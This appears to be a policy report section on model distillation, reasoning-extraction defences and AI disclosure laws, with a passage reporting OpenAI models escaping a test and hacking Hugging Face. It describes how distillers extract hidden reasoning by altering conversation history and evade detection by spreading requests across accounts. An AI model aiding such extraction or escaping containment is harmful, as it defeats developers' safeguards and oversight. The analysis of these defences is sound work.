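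Every block notice should include a way to appeal. The reviewer needs enough context to judge the request, and the reply can confirm a mistake without revealing which words triggered the filter. Developers should add confirmed mistakes to a permanent test set so that the next version of the filter doesn't repeat them. A user who keeps appealing blocks on legitimate but restricted work needs a route to vetted access, because a more accurate filter would still block those requests.

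Appeals undercount wrongly blocked requests, since many users won't appeal and some will stop asking. In discussing the hidden restriction on AI research, Mowshowitz made the related point that worry about a filter can do more damage than the filter itself if far more organisations worry about it than are affected by it. A short survey of people in the restricted fields, including those who have stopped using the model, would reveal some of what appeals miss.

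Before loosening a filter, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same traffic and focus on the requests that only the old one blocks, since the change would let these through. Suppose there are 8,500 such requests, and reviewers read a random 500 and find nothing harmful. By the same rule of thumb as before, up to about 0.6% of the 8,500, or 51 requests, could still be harmful. That may be acceptable for minor cyber misuse but not for biological weapons. For biological weapons, the new filter should also match the old one on a fixed set of harmful requests and against attackers not included in its training.

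The developer should set these conditions before seeing the results, release the looser version to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready. It should also publish the change in the catch rate alongside the fall in wrong blocks. A deliberately crude filter needs a review date. Anthropic said at launch that it hoped to narrow Fable 5's biology filter as soon as possible, and did so about eight weeks later. If it had published a review date, biologists would have known when to try again, and the company would have had to explain any delay.

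## Stopping others from copying a model through its outputs

A company can copy much of a model's skill by collecting a few million of its answers on subjects such as debugging and data analysis, then using them to train its own model. Engineers call this distillation. It is harder to spot than the misuse that the biology and cyber filters screen for, because each answer can be harmless on its own. Anthropic made distillation one of the restricted areas for Fable 5, separately from its restriction on help with frontier AI development.

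### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A typical project has five steps:

1. Engineers write or collect prompts in an area where the student is weak, such as repairing software.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning text (the working it writes out before answering) if they can get it.
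3. They discard bad answers. With code, they can run each program and keep only those that pass its tests.
4. They train the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.
5. They usually continue with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at tasks. The teacher can help here too, by writing tasks or grading attempts.

In the fourth step, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

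*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the student gave that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. If a short answer has three tokens and the student gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is about 3.2, mostly from the third token. If training raises the third probability to 0.6, the loss falls to about 1.4.

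Nathan Lambert, a critic of the hidden restriction in June, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 method, a student model learned to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher chose. Companies that sell access through an API don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders have to work with the text. Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data and considers it arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

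Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run or can fit on a phone, and they adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. A distilled model can even outperform the public version of the model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to Anthropic distilling from internal versions of Opus.

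Distillation becomes illicit when the developer of the teacher model has forbidden it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, uses "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) for unauthorised copying, which often involves covert access. It warns that each common method also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult.

### The commercial motive and the safety motive

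The commercial objection to distilling a model is that a competitor gets some of its abilities much faster and at much lower cost than by developing them independently. The safety objection is that the copy may have dangerous abilities without the original's protections, which would be a concern even if the copier never sold anything.

A rule written only for safety would concentrate on dangerous skills and might exempt a student model with strong safeguards, while one written only to protect sales would also cover harmless skills and careful competitors. OpenAI's usage policy of 20 November looks more like the second kind. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the policy forbids customers to use the company's models or outputs to produce training data, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's, even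 if they do the work for someone else.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the lost traffic at trillions of tokens. Giving up this revenue shows that Anthropic takes distillation seriously, but it doesn't show which motive matters more, because a company would also turn away these customers if it expected to lose more in future sales to their copies.

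### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar claim about coding, warning that distilled models keep strong abilities but learn little or nothing of the original's safety training.

The claim is true of the layers outside the model. Someone who distills a model, like someone who steals its weights, doesn't get the developer's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and would have to build their own.

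Trained refusals may carry over to the student model, because it can learn to refuse from examples of refusals. But a distiller collecting answers about programming will gather few refusals and may discard them as failed answers. Whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests then depends mainly on the distiller's own safety training.

Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer accused of distillation, refused nearly all the clearly dangerous requests in Applied Scientific's biology test. This rules out the simple version of Anthropic's claim, in which a distilled model always answers everything. It doesn't refute the broader claim, since the refusals may have come from Moonshot's own training and the test covered only biology. Users can also train away a model's refusals if its developer publishes the weights.

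There is better evidence that dangerous abilities carry over. For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI trained student models on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work, then gave them two tests of offensive and security skill. 日本時事新聞 reports that students scored higher when they learned from the full reasoning text than from summaries, and that OpenAI concluded that even records of permitted work can teach skills beyond that work. To test the other half of the safety argument, OpenAI would also have to measure how often each student refused harmful requests before and after training.

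### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running large distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What Anthropic says it wanted |
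|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

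Anthropic did not publish the data behind these claims, and its post includes no response from any of the three companies, so outsiders can't check the attributions or weigh them against the companies' explanations. The breakdown is more informative than the total because DeepSeek, the best-known of the three and the first named in Anthropic's post, had by far the smallest share.

Other American companies made similar complaints. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, cited two of them in her Senate testimony of April 2026: an OpenAI letter to the House committee on competition with China, and a report by Google's threat intelligence group that covers distillation (Toner, 2026). OpenAI had told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models.

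More accusations followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a chapter on illicit distillation. The only misuse case in the report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation, but the report covers only a selection of notable cases, so this doesn't show that distillers are the main abusers of those models. Anthropic also says Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the cyber skills of leading US models.

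At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that had begun in early July and attributed its core to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI said that the operators had manipulated the model through its normal interface, and had not broken the company's encryption, compromised a database or reached users' stored conversations. Distillers need not break into a system, though a Reuters article, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026), had called the conduct in Anthropic's September report hacking.

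### Why detection has to join accounts

The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they ran for three months, the average account sent about seven exchanges a day, which is light use for a programmer. Some accounts must have sent far more than others, but a limit strict enough to catch the average one would also stop many ordinary customers.

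OpenAI's July campaign spread its requests even more thinly. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests, roughly four each.

The content of a single prompt doesn't reveal that the sender is trying to copy the model. For example, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to base its findings on real data with complete, transparent reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic noticed the campaign because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

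A developer therefore has to look for links between accounts. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing in the DeepSeek traffic. Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. If each of three signs appeared in 1% of honest accounts, and the signs were independent, only one honest account in a million would show all three.

A shared payment card, network and prompt aren't independent signs of distillation, because employees of one company or students on the same course may share all three. A developer that treats them as separate pieces of evidence will ban legitimate groups. It also has to deal with distillers who deliberately mix their traffic with other people's. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

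Stricter identity checks would help. Anthropic tightened them for education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most often. But as Toner told the Senate, AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

### What reasoning text is worth to a copier

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the autumn mainly protect their models' reasoning text. Both companies withhold the full reasoning from users because a model trained to copy another learns more from how the original reached an answer than from the answer alone.

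Anthropic tried to measure the difference between training a student model on full reasoning and training it on summaries, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. 许 reports that the student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems. Chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though repeated training runs might give different gaps.

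The comparison is incomplete without the student model's score before it learned from Claude. If that score was 50%, the summaries produced about 72% of the improvement that the full reasoning did, so hiding the full text protected relatively little. If it was 70%, the summaries produced only about 17% of the improvement.

In OpenAI's experiment, both students started from the same model, and OpenAI tested them before and after a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens.

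| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The full reasoning helped in all four comparisons. But with a much smaller allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the result on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%, possibly because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI plans to repeat the work with other students and training methods, which seems necessary before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

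The results also show that a distiller can make large gains without the full reasoning text. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, almost four times the lead that the student trained on full reasoning still had at the end.

### The defences disclosed in October

Anthropic described its new measures on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Some had been in place since late August. They work at several points, and most have some downside for honest developers.

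| Measure | What Anthropic does | Possible cost to a legitimate developer |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted reasoning | Returns reasoning text in a form that only its own servers can read | Can't inspect the full working |
| Preserved thinking | Checks that the conversation before each piece of reasoning is unaltered | Has to change software that edits old messages |
| Account matching | On some models, ignores reasoning that came from an unrelated account | Slower, more expensive answers after switching accounts |
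| Classifiers | Block attempts to extract reasoning | Loses a small share of legitimate requests |
| Usage limits and bans | Restricts or closes accounts that keep trying | May lose access through a mistaken match |
| Charges | Bills for requests that an accurate enough filter blocks | Pays for the filter's mistakes |

Preserved thinking concerns Claude's encrypted reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with the rest of the history on every new message in a long API conversation. Many programs edit that history. Distillers do too, because altering earlier messages is a common way to extract protected reasoning. Anthropic's servers now check that each piece of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and return an error if anything has changed.

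Anthropic introduced the check in stages. According to its help page *Preserved thinking*, on Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models the check applies only to API accounts created since 31 August, because new accounts produce the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. Exempting older accounts spared existing customers some disruption but gave distillers a reason to buy or hijack old accounts.

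The classifiers use a two-stage design like the one for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests and are nearly as strong as its safeguards against help with biological weapons. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. On 24 September it resumed charging for blocked requests wherever the filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

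OpenAI's approach is similar. It trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, and runs classifiers on requests and answers. The classifiers on answers also check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there without appearing in the reply. OpenAI also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

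### What honest developers pay

The most common reason to edit a conversation is to shorten it. Suppose a company runs a coding agent and, to save money, replaces old messages with a summary every 50 steps. Under preserved thinking, the first request after each summary would fail. The company can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes and recommends it only as a stopgap.

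The long-term solution is to use Anthropic's own tool for summarising old messages, which is still in beta. Programs that insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task may also need changes. OpenAI's customers have much the same choice, because editing an earlier message makes the API discard the reasoning that followed. In both cases, the developer becomes more dependent on one supplier's tools. One small benefit is that leaving the history unaltered lowers the bill, because the API can reuse earlier computation. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

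A false-positive rate of 0.1% also matters more to some customers than to others. Someone who asks ten questions a day would be wrongly blocked at most about once every 100 days. If errors were independent, an agent that makes 200 requests to finish one task would have up to an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. But errors will cluster in certain kinds of work, such as that of a mathematics teacher, whose requests for complete worked solutions are quite similar to a distiller's.

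A less obvious drawback is that customers can't see what their agents are thinking. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong in long automated jobs. He concedes that reasoning text isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. The objection applies to hiding reasoning in general, which OpenAI did well before November, and summaries still give some warning. It is strongest for businesses that let agents delete files or spend money, because a summary may leave out the sentence that would have made someone stop the job.

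Anthropic said in February that it was also working on ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Summarising the model's reasoning does this openly. Altering answers in ways users couldn't see would raise the main objection to June's hidden restriction again, that people can't tell a deliberate change from an ordinary mistake.

### Whether the defences work

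Anthropic said in October that early evidence suggested its methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is the same range.

The claim concerns reasoning text, so distillers may still be collecting final answers. 日本時事新聞 describes the fall as applying to Anthropic's own platform, but the February campaigns also used cloud companies that resell Claude. Anthropic can also only count the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of data a month, of which Anthropic detected 90. After the new defences, it detects 5, but distillers who have found better disguises take another 20 undetected. Anthropic would report a fall of 94%, while the true fall would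 be 75%.

OpenAI avoided this problem by attacking its own models. Six AI attackers tried to extract protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences and from GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user and could adapt their approach. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for reasoning from earlier questions, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning on the question the model was currently answering.

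These are large improvements, although both the model and the defences changed between the tests. A low success rate still isn't enough by itself. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had had a 54% chance of success, about 8,600 would have worked. At 0.2%, about 32 would have. A distiller who wanted millions of examples would have to make an enormous number of attempts before OpenAI closed the accounts. But OpenAI chose the attackers in these tests, and human distillers with a financial incentive may do better.

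Anthropic acknowledged that distillers may turn to less protected models, and urged other developers, cloud platforms and resellers to adopt similar measures. It added that they have financial incentives not to, since defences are expensive and distillers pay for what they take. In June, before the autumn measures, CNAS (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, judged existing defences insufficient. The report also discusses a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April.

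### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If this is true, those advances are weaker evidence that US limits on chip exports have failed, and Anthropic supports such limits.

Others share this view. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft through distillation was clearly part of the reason for China's rapid progress. It also reports that David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

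Lambert is more doubtful. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on its next model, and suspects that a small team was experimenting. He takes the Moonshot and MiniMax figures more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an openly developed model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens at the stage where a model learns from example answers. The companies may therefore have collected 7 to 20 times as much, enough to improve a model meaningfully if they used it well.

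But using another model's outputs well is difficult. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse. The best models also now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts, so another company's model can't do that part for it. Lambert concludes that Anthropic's concern is fair, but that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what these laboratories achieve after the first stage of training.

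OpenAI's later experiment partly supports both sides. The students that had seen full reasoning stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, at least with the largest allowance, so the copied data still had value. But reinforcement learning produced most of the final score on SEC-bench Pro, even though OpenAI used only a light version. The experiment doesn't settle whether a laboratory that runs it on a large scale would depend less on the copied data or use that data as a better starting point.

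Lambert also thought it nearly impossible to block distillation completely while companies sell API access. The October figures are consistent with his view, because they show a reduction in one kind of data. But they also suggest that a developer can make the most valuable data much scarcer.

If the supply of reasoning text from American models has fallen by 90% or more, laboratories that relied on it should improve more slowly in 2027 than they otherwise would. If they keep improving at the same pace, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic believes. This would be only a rough test, because these laboratories may have stockpiled data, found other models to distill or obtained more chips.

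### What system cards disclose about distillation

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 discloses the restriction. The card dates from June, so it doesn't cover a check that began in August or charges that resumed in late September. Customers have to read a blog post, a help page and the developer guide to follow these changes.

OpenAI gives the subject more prominence. The table of contents in Mowshowitz's review shows that the GPT-6.2 card has a section called "Distillation Safeguards" within its account of safeguards against severe risks, and the card's highlights mention stronger protection against unauthorised distillation. By putting the section there, OpenAI presents copying as a safety matter alongside jailbreaks and security. The company published its training experiment three days later in the separate report. Since the card has a changelog, OpenAI could add later results of this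 kind to it.

The usual way system cards justify restrictions also works poorly for distillation. For biology or cybersecurity, a developer can test what the model can do and compare the result with a capability threshold. The danger from copying depends on other people, including how much data they can collect, how well they train on it and what safeguards they add. Tests of the teacher model alone can't measure these factors. An experiment with student models, like OpenAI's, comes much closer.

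Outsiders can check a few things themselves. Anyone with an API account can confirm that altering an old message produces the documented error. A business can count how many of its own requests the extraction filter blocks, and check whether they were legitimate and whether it had to pay for them. Several businesses could pool their counts to test the 0.1% claim. To have a good chance of detecting a rate twice that high, they would need tens of thousands of ordinary requests, which a large software company could easily supply. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November report contains no false-positive rate, so its customers have no published figure to test.

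The attributions, the number of accounts that belonged to real distillers and the 90 to 99% fall are all based on private logs. An auditor with access to those logs could check a sample of banned accounts, including any whose owners appealed, and examine how Anthropic estimated what it missed. The auditor could do this without publishing distillers' methods or the signs that reveal them.

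## What laws and company frameworks require to be disclosed

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish certain facts with each release, which they can do in the system card. New York will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union relies more on reports that only regulators see, and the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments.

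| | Public | Regulator only | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | Serious incidents; summaries of the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models | Anything further in the system card |
| European Union | A summary of the training content | Serious incidents; technical documentation on request | Signing the code of practice, which adds a full model report for the regulator and sometimes a public summary |
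| White House accord | None | None | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report containing:

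- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- the intended uses;
- "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how involved outside evaluators were, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They must publish the framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

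A system card that contains all this would satisfy the law, but a much shorter document would also satisfy it. The list does not include how often a filter triggers, how many legitimate requests it blocks or which model answers instead. Anthropic voluntarily published such figures for Fable 5.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although Fable 5's cyber filters are largely meant to stop such people.

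The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's defence in June was that weaker AI models could find the same software flaws, but that would not meet this exception by itself.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

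Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. A smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The attorney general can also seek a fine when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable.

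Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these documents through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

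*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this as a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. It includes the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California has to make. That choice affects enforcement because very vague commitments are hard to break.

### New York's RAISE Act

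Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's transparency report requirement almost word for word, including the item on general restrictions. It also has the same rules on redactions and misleading statements, and differs from California's law mainly in other provisions.

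| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
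| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to demand more | The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature | The regulator can adopt rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements |

The last difference could matter most for request restrictions because New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, might be able to require figures on wrongly blocked requests without a new law. The office would have to show that the requirement served safety and transparency.

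The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A large developer that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement can be charged $1,000 a day. Registration mostly covers ownership and contacts, so the public will learn little from it about what a model refuses. A week later, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

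Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, supports this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. That is a good reason not to write a list of forbidden requests into law, but a weaker reason not to require developers to disclose basic facts about their filters, since they could update the disclosures as easily as the filters.

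### The European Union

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The act requires a public summary of the content used for training, but not a public system card.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers systemic risks, such as models helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Signatories write a safety framework and a model report, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens to a model card. According to the law firm BCLP, they must send the report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, before they put the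 model on the market.

The model report required by the code's seventh commitment covers much more than California's list. The developer has to describe the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It also has to explain how safeguards differ between versions of the model, which would cover the difference between Fable and Mythos. The description of the model's intended behaviour includes the system prompt and the topics on which it should refuse requests.

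The public receives less information than regulators do. The code's tenth commitment calls for developers to publish a summary of the model report, but only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and developers can remove details that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. When California passed its law, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the EU requires similar disclosures to go directly to regulators rather than to the public.

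Businesses that build products on a model have a separate right to information. The form in the code's *Transparency Chapter*, introduced by Oliver and Bommasani, marks whether each item is for these businesses, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years and provide it on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

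Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that have not signed must still fulfil the act's duties, but must show that they comply in another way.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027 (Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). When Fable 5 came out in June, the duties already applied, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

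### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires disclosure if, between periodic risk reports, the company releases a model significantly more capable than those the last report covered. Anthropic must then publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis, which it can include in the system card. Anthropic decides what counts as significantly more capable.

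In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that with every major model it would publish the scope of testing, the results in each risk area and the reasons for release. For a model rated High, it would add information about the safeguards, with redactions where needed. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in its September 2025 framework, which says the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

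Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in its safety framework, but it can be unclear which document is the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the older policy also counts, whatever Anthropic calls it. No court has tested this interpretation.

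### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

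In early December, the companies agreed to have internal safety teams and external auditors in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews are also due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

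These commitments concern how companies check themselves, and none requires them to publish anything. An auditor might find that a filter works badly or that a system card omits a restriction, but customers would learn this only if someone released the finding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. Her concern is still reasonable, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy.

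The federal government also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, which followed an executive order of 2 June. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the scheme's terms, arguing that a confidential process would give the government priority access to new models without public scrutiny.

### Complaints and investigations

The closest thing to a test case over a system card came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework committed the company to adding safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was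 "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy.

This defence holds if OpenAI only explained what its framework had always meant. If the explanation materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Developers have a lot of freedom if they can decide what a promise means in the same system card that reports whether they kept it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no fine or lawsuit over a system card is publicly known.

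California's most visible investigation concerns an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, in *Rob Bonta*).

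Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. This is partly because the law counts an unauthorised intrusion by a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

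### Would a silent restriction have to be disclosed?

The legal texts only partly settle what a large developer would have to disclose if it secretly made answers worse whenever a filter flagged a request. Anthropic did this for about two days in June with requests about building advanced AI.

| Who would need to know | Settled text | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The user, when the answer arrives | SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no notice | General consumer law may require one |
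| The public in California and New York | The developer must publish general restrictions on use | Whether a technical limit is a restriction on use |
| The EU AI Office | Signatories must describe safeguards and intended refusals | Whether a limit on AI research is a safeguard against systemic risk |
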